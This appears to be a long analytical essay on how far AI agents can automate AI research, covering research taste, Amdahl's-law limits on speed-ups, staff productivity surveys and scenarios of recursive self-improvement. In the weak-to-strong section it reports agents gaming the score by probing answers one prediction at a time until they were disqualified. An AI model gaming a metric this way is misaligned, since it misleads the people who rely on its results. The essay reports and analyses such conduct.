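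Newer models did no better. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 4.3 out of 100 for matching human ideas when the researchers assigned no topic, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 1.4. Human papers scored 13.6 for matching one another's ideas. The newer model's proposals were also far more alike, so they covered fewer of the ideas that people pursued. Low variety was only part of the problem. When the researchers assigned topics and let the agents see one another's proposals, Flash-Lite's variety score roughly tripled, but its score for matching human ideas rose only to 2.3.

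One objection is that this test rewards conformity, since it would count a brilliant proposal as a miss if no human had thought of it. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper were rated lowest, which suggests that few of them were good ideas that the test had missed. A better objection is that Flash-Lite and some of the other models are small and cheap, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

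The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. In *TasteVal*, people supply the problem and the model sees a score after each experiment, whereas in *IdeaTaste* the model gets neither a problem nor scores. Taste in running a series of experiments appears to improve with general capability, but taste in choosing what to propose may not, so taste is probably more than one skill.

### Why models might lack taste, and for how long

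Models may lack an ability that scaling can't supply. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that language models still stumble on trick questions that require them to doubt the premise, even as they master far more technical tests. They also cite an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, kept notes on what they had learned and got no better. If models do lack such an ability, the bottleneck will last until someone finds a method that can supply it, and nobody knows whether that would take months or decades. Of the explanations for the bottleneck, this one makes a long stall most plausible.

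Taste may instead be tacit knowledge, which people pick up by running experiments and watching most of them fail. Models learn from published papers, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, notes that researchers typically publish only what worked. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested the effect of giving models the missing records. It collected more than 2,600 experiments, which had used over 171,000 H100 hours, and asked models to predict the results of new ones. Knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. This sometimes helped more than switching to a different model. When agents used the predictions to decide what to try, their best improvement was 15.8 per cent larger, or 11.6 per cent larger if the knowledge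 came from other settings.

A shortage of tacit knowledge would probably not last long. Those experiments took about 66 chip-hours each on average, and a laboratory that runs research agents already records every failure. The companies with the most records of past experiments would have a head start.

The remaining possibility is that taste can be learned, but only slowly and expensively. A small experiment can show within an hour whether an idea was good, whereas a frontier training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). A new research programme may take years to produce results. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) identifies the lack of clear signals for learning and evaluating taste as a problem for this whole area of research.

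Researchers have tried to get around this with quicker substitutes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations as the training signal. The resulting model could judge papers from later years and unfamiliar fields, and a second model learned to propose ideas that rated higher for likely impact in the paper's own tests. But citations partly measure popularity, and they take years to build up.

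Benchmark results are more direct evidence. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system on pairs of ideas from conference papers. The system picked the idea that had worked better 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On unpublished ideas its accuracy fell to 63.6 per cent, which is still useful for deciding which experiment to run first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that even small models can learn to make such forecasts from 11,488 pairs of ideas. But both ideas in each pair serve the same goal, and choosing the better method for a given goal is a narrower skill than choosing the goal.

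If slow feedback explains models' lack of research taste, they should acquire it first in work with cheap experiments and clear scores, and last in choices such as whether to abandon the Transformer. For some questions, better feedback may never come. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research includes vague tasks on which neither people nor AI systems would notice systematic errors. Training a model on judgements of such work could teach it to give convincing but wrong answers.

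### Experiments with a score to improve

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project shows how far agents can get when the score is clear. The problem was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(result of the new method − weak teacher's result) ÷ (result with correct answers − weak teacher's result)

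If the weak teacher scored 60 per cent and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with correct answers, recovering 23 per cent of that 20-point gap would give a score of 64.6 per cent, and recovering 97 per cent would give 79.4 per cent.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days (800 hours in total) proposing and testing their own ideas, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Wen and colleagues admit they had expected some of the successful directions to fail, so human taste would have ruled those out.

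People still made several important choices. They picked the problem because it had a single objective score, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. The agents also cheated. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

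The agents' methods carried over only partly to new tasks and models. On mathematics and coding, which the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 94 per cent and 47 per cent of the gap respectively. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect a flaw in how they applied it, but also say the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data at hand.

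*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for reducing one kind of misbehaviour, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

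Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The people had one attempt and never saw a result, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Their other comparison is more informative about taste. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Distinct starting points had helped in the weak-to-strong project, so the difference between the two findings may be due to the problems studied. These were well-studied failures, and the published literature already pointed to promising methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals belonged to a single family.

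In another test, closer to real AI development, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures under study, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

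Anthropic suggests, based on the weak-to-strong results, that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. That is plausible when each trial takes little compute. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip, so 150 attempts took roughly 75 chip-hours. If each idea needed a week on a thousand chips, the same search would take about 25 million chip-hours. Agents could not find a new architecture by brute force if its advantage appeared only at large scale.

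### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional chips for experiments. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

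The agents handled all the engineering and started well. Both authors said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Then the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and gave up on them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not look for another, though it had 110 hours left. It concluded that no solution of the kind it wanted existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model.

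An agent using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in a similar way on one of the questions, although it did find a real-world dataset. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth saying. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They haven't yet tested later models such as Opus 5, and they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or had merely stuck to an early conclusion.

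The agents had reasonable ideas but dropped them on flimsy evidence, which doesn't quite fit the usual sceptical view that models can't come up with good ideas. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers far more readily than they arrived at the same concrete approaches. A large part of what the models lack seems to be judgement about how hard to push an idea before abandoning it. Neither study tested whether a model could recognise a question that nobody was asking, which is the part of taste that finding a successor to the Transformer might require.

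Anthropic tested models on smaller decisions. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

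Anthropic had chosen those moments because the researcher was wrong, so a model could win without especially good judgement. The company therefore ran the test on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. That result is reassuring about the judge, since one that always favoured Claude would have done so there too. But with win rates of 64 per cent when the researcher was wrong and 20 per cent when the researcher chose well, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were mistakes.

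A model could still help as a second opinion if the researcher knew when to listen to it. That takes taste, because the researcher would have to recognise the bad moments as they happened, whereas Anthropic found them with hindsight. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is encouraging but uncertain, because with 129 moments, chance could move either figure by about eight percentage points.

### Anthropic's two replies

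Favaro and Clark concede in Anthropic's essay that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce this kind of judgement. They reply first that it may not matter much, because most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. They say Claude is already good at this, so even if it never acquired taste, people could set directions while it did the rest.

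This is a good argument for compounding gains, but a stall is still possible because faster incremental work also uses up a good idea faster. Suppose people take five years to find a major new idea and another five to exploit it. If AI made the exploitation ten times faster, the whole cycle would shrink from ten years to five and a half, so long-run progress would less than double. Most of the cycle would be spent looking for the next idea. AI might also shorten that search by letting people test many more candidates. If it halved the search time, the cycle would take three years.

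Chan and colleagues, including Clark, think an intelligence explosion could still happen even if some tasks resist automation, as long as automation elsewhere moves quickly enough. They call the evidence indirect and say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult. Their reply therefore depends on how much current methods can still be improved, and measuring Claude's skill at incremental work can't settle that.

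Favaro and Clark also suggest that taste might be one more skill that AI systems fail at for a time and then learn, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The *TasteVal* results support this for running experiments, and the next-step test supports it more weakly. The precedents are less convincing, because it is easy to list the skills that models have acquired and forget the ones they haven't. People have also written many explanations of jokes for models to learn from, but very few records of the research they abandoned.

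AI labs can partly fix models' lack of research taste by keeping records of their failed experiments, which would help models judge the next experiment. Labs can't fix the choice of a new paradigm this way, because the history of AI contains only a few successful examples. This is a reason to expect models to learn this part of taste last, but they may still learn it, since the people who found those paradigms had even fewer examples to learn from.

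## The case for compounding gains with humans in charge

Favaro and Clark argue that gains can compound even if AI doesn't acquire research taste. In Anthropic's essay, they estimate that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people spent most of their time on that, each researcher would steer far more research, which they think implies "compounding acceleration".

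Researchers will almost certainly get more done if AI does most of their work. But the gains will compound only if AI keeps taking over more of the work or the ideas that researchers test keep getting better.

### How much faster research could go

Suppose a piece of research takes one unit of time. AI then speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone. The part that AI doesn't touch still takes 1 − *p*, and the other part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

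speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work tenfold, the research takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 per cent would limit the speed-up to 5 times. If AI handles 95 per cent of the work, the limit is 20 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10× faster | Speed-up if AI is 100× faster | Ceiling |
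| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

By this arithmetic, Favaro and Clark's largest numbers would be very hard to reach. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, each has to do 100 times as much, so the part that AI can't speed up must have taken no more than 1 per cent of the original time. A project that used to take one person a year, or about 2,000 hours, could take less than 20 hours of human attention. For 100 people to do the work of 100,000, it could take less than two hours.

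### When gains compound

A laboratory that automated 80 per cent of its research and stopped there would get one lasting jump in pace. Suppose its researchers, working without AI, would triple algorithmic efficiency every year. If automation made their research go 3.6 times as fast, efficiency would rise about 50-fold each year, assuming that chips and good ideas didn't run short. Efficiency was already compounding before AI arrived, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and the automation would raise that rate only once.

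Faster models alone would not keep raising the overall speed-up for long. If AI did the same 80 per cent of the work a hundred times faster than people, instead of ten times, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 to only 4.8. Giving AI more of the work has a larger effect, since halving people's share doubles the maximum speed-up. To keep doubling it, the laboratory would have to cut that share from 20 per cent to 10, then 5, then 2.5.

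Better ideas could also speed up progress. Amdahl's law applies to how long a given piece of research takes, not how much it achieves. If stronger models proposed better experiments, or people chose better ones because they had seen more results, progress could keep accelerating even if the division of labour between people and AI stayed the same.

### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, which is probably an underestimate. The company's tracking misses some of Claude's contributions, and other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that models were writing or co-writing a similar share of his company's code, according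 to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

These percentages can't be used as *p* in Amdahl's law, because *p* is a share of working time. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI fully automated 80 per cent of that coding, *p* would be 40 per cent, and the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

In one narrow test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that a real model could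 be trained 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because it shows a very large improvement in under a year on work with a fixed goal and a clear score.

Claude has also improved at work with less clear goals. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so this figure may be somewhat too high. In one open-ended task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

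In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of how work is divided between people and AI, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic again used its own models to make the ratings. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But compounding requires AI's share of the work to grow quickly, as it did over those six months.

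OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that someone still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

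The most independent account of the division of labour between people and AI comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that staff told METR AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by contributing on its own. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat). So the compounding gains scenario fairly describes how Anthropic worked in late 2026, at least in its division of labour.

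### What eight times as much code is worth

Code per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times by the first quarter of 2026 and eight times by the second. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this implies (Kwa, 2026).

He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI has sped up nothing else. In the simplest model, research output is the amount of code raised to the power of 0.5, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power of 0.5. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

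Amdahl's law describes the stricter case in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, even an infinitely fast AI could at most have doubled their code output, because the other work would also have doubled and filled all their time. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code. Either researchers have found ways to use more code for each project, or much of the new code adds little.

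Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers would have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made them far faster per hour for them to produce eight times as much code. If code replaces other work well, they would have spent more time coding, and a smaller hourly gain would explain the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel, and the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

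The assumed share of researchers' time spent on coding matters much more. At 30 per cent, the same simple model would give an uplift of about 1.9, and at 70 per cent, about 4.3. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people what seemed reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty.

Kwa also considers whether the new code is as good as the old. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Allowing for a factor of 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, would bring the uplift down to around 2. People also now write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that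 draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a rebuild of a project's whole statistical method for one check.

His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though he says that others at METR disagree. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed only 1.55 in April 2026, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Neither figure measures how much the whole company speeds up, because research also needs chips. Greenblatt thought that even a true fourfold gain in researchers' labour would speed up AI progress only about 1.75 times.

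### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's researchers have reported much larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at an average of about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

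The rise from four to 12 isn't a like-for-like comparison, because four is a median and 12 is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. And if AI had made someone 12 times as productive, then by Amdahl's law the work AI can't speed up must have taken at most a twelfth of their old working time, or 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Those 40 minutes would have to include all their meetings and all their thinking about what to do next. That may be true of a few programmers, but it is hard to believe of a research team.

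METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from informal Slack polls, and staff had put little effort into them. METR also pointed out that a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In its review (2026) of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

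People asked how much more they achieve may also report how much faster they work instead. When METR (2026) asked about both in its own survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The extra tasks that AI makes possible are usually ones that weren't worth doing before. On one version of the question about value, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027, a smaller increase than in the year before.

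The best reason to distrust all these answers is an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded their screens as they worked, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. AI actually increased their working time by 19 per cent, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

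The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of 2026, and worked on large projects they had known for five years on average. But they also overestimated their speed by about half, thinking they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, and that error may have persisted. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll to about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and people who use AI all day may have become better at judging how much it speeds them up.

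Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and a larger group, but the results were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it struggled to time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

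A later pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is some of the best evidence that gains are still growing from one model to the next. But the pilot covered only one task, and it had a clear score, the kind of task on which models have improved most.

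### Where the work piles up

As AI speeds up one step, people spend more of their time on the others. At Anthropic, code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, so the company automated part of it, and Claude now reviews every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website, it found that this automated review would have caught about a third of them, which still leaves plenty for people to check.

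Automated tests can't take over the rest of the checking yet. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the projects' tests. A team that receives eight times as many changes therefore needs either much more reviewing or much better code. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good.

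The pressure also reaches other companies. Developers made about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they and their agents were making 275 million a week, and GitHub was struggling to add capacity fast enough.

Much of this extra code never becomes a product that people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. As a rough check using Amdahl's law, if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work of a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The gap between coding and releases could therefore reflect how much of making software isn't coding,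 even if the extra code was useful.

The flat downloads are more worrying for the case for compounding gains, because they suggest that users didn't want the additional software. A commenter on Kwa's note described the same problem in product development, where a team that can write code more easily tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. AI research has an advantage here, because a laboratory can use a better training method as soon as it works, without waiting for users to adopt it. But the laboratory still has to find that method among a growing number of experiments, and Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than they can pursue.

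### Could this scenario last?

If gains compound because people do less and less of the work, people may eventually do none of it, and compounding gains would be only a stage on the way to full recursive self-improvement. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year (Mowshowitz). METR also saw "some signs" that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

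That extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work Claude has already taken over, but it is probably harder. Laboratories hand over the easiest tasks first, and those that remain include choosing research directions, where the evidence of improvement is weakest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside AI companies is much messier than benchmarks. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that its agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, as are the six months behind the rise to 26 per cent.

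People could also keep making the main decisions while their share of the work shrank almost to nothing. When a laboratory's staff grows tenfold, its head of research doesn't need ten times as long to choose a direction. If the new staff were AI agents, each human decision would cover more work. The agents would have to make the smaller decisions themselves, such as which experiment to run next and when to give up. The *TasteVal* results suggest that they could make many of these well, at least when each experiment returns a score. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on reasonable hypotheses too early, so agents working without a score might need more supervision than this arrangement allows.

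Keeping people in charge would sacrifice more speed as AI did the rest of the work faster. When AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, automating the last 20 per cent at the same speed would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 10, a little less than a threefold gain. When AI does 95 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, automating the last 5 per cent would raise it from about 17 to 100, a sixfold gain. A laboratory with close rivals would find such a gain hard to turn down. If AI could make the remaining decisions as well as people do, humans would stay in charge only where companies or governments insisted on it.

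## The case for full recursive self-improvement

If AI systems could make the remaining research decisions as well as people do, laboratories could develop new models without human researchers. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) makes the classic argument about what would happen next.

### Good's argument and its gap

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. People would have designed the first one, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The improved machine could then design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

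These premises support a series of ever better machines, but they don't imply anything about how quickly the machines improve. Suppose each machine takes a year to design its successor, and improvements get harder to find. The first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, the next is 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Humans do none of the work, yet no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original. So fully automating research does not by itself make progress accelerate, because each gain also has to speed up research by more than it makes the next gain harder to find.

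Good also assumed more than he needed to. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), points out that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, so long as it surpasses them at enough. A system could begin improving AI while it was still very bad at running a hospital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", called the system that would start the process a "seed AI", according to Salvaggio.

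### Researchers that can be copied

Chan and colleagues gave the argument its modern form in September 2026. They think an intelligence explosion is possible, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The paper's 22 authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark, who work for rival companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI.

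Proponents of full recursive self-improvement focus on software because a laboratory can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI systems would enlarge the research workforce, which would then build better AI systems and enlarge the workforce again.

A company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can spare. The copies work in parallel without rest, and each starts with everything the model has learned, while a human researcher needs years of training. Chan and colleagues estimate how many such researchers OpenAI could run, using tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write:

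10 trillion tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The estimate ranges from two million to 200 million, allowing for a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI with an expert researcher's skills would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers. The number of copies can also overstate how much research they would do, because many might duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues accept that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

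The workforce of AI researchers could grow without new chips. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after between eight months and just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, though, so reaching a hundredfold increase through software alone would take longer.

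### The skills that have arrived so far

No laboratory has an AI system that could fill these jobs yet. The main reason to expect one is that AI systems have learned the skills of AI research one after another. At Anthropic, people wrote all the code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

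AI systems have also moved beyond coding. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, but a few years earlier no AI system could have done any of this.

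AI still lacks skills besides research taste. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Debugging has clearer goals than choosing a research direction, so this gap should be among the easier ones to close. If it stayed open for long, that would count against the idea that AI will soon acquire each missing skill.

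The leaders of the two companies say the loop has already begun to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (quoted in Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*). He did not claim the process was fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

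Pachocki bases this on internal results, which outsiders can't check. His company seems to be acting on the belief. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has given this a lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. This is good evidence that he believes his claim, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

Both men used their forecasts to argue for slowing down. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and thought AI might soon become capable of it.

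### What would set the pace

According to Favaro and Clark, the pace of full recursive self-improvement would depend on compute and on how efficiently AI systems learn to use it. Without human researchers, nearly everything a laboratory needed for research would run on chips. The laboratory would add researchers by running more copies of a model, and their experiments would need chips too. Human working hours would no longer limit progress, as they do under compounding gains.

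Spending at OpenAI has started to move this way. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August, according to a company chart described by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026).

More efficient algorithms can substitute for additional chips. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, calls these efficiency gains "compute multipliers" in a video, transcribed by Willison, that the company made for investors before its stock-market listing. A fourfold multiplier would let a laboratory train the same model with a quarter of the compute, or a better model with the same compute. Brown says the multipliers stack, so a twofold and a threefold multiplier together give a sixfold gain.

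Stacking multipliers, however, only produces growth at a steady rate. A laboratory that found a 1.5-fold multiplier every three months would increase its effective compute about fivefold every year on the same chips. For growth to accelerate, the multipliers would have to get bigger or arrive more often. Brown expects them to arrive more often, because Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself".

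Brown was speaking to potential investors, and his fourfold multiplier was hypothetical. Real multipliers can be much smaller. It would take about 70 gains the size of AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent speed-up of Gemini's training to double effective compute. Some gains would also overlap, since two methods that remove the same waste can't both save the full amount. But a million agents could look for gains too small to justify a human researcher's time.

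Finding multipliers takes compute too, because researchers have to test them. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while working toward bigger models, and says meaningful progress on them tends to go with access to compute. On that view, a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers but few chips would soon fall behind one with many chips.

Compute alone isn't enough, though, because some work has to happen in order. A laboratory can run a thousand small experiments at once, but it can't test a finished model before training it. The time each step takes therefore limits how often the loop can repeat, however many chips the laboratory has.

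### One generation from start to finish

To develop a new generation of the model, agents would first read the records of earlier experiments and propose changes to its design, data or training. Thousands of copies could do this in a day, though choosing well among their proposals would require good judgment.

The agents would then test the most promising changes on small models. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, nine agents worked for five days on one problem with a clear score. Preparing a frontier model would take longer, at a guess four weeks, because the agents would have to combine many changes and check that the gains held up at larger sizes.

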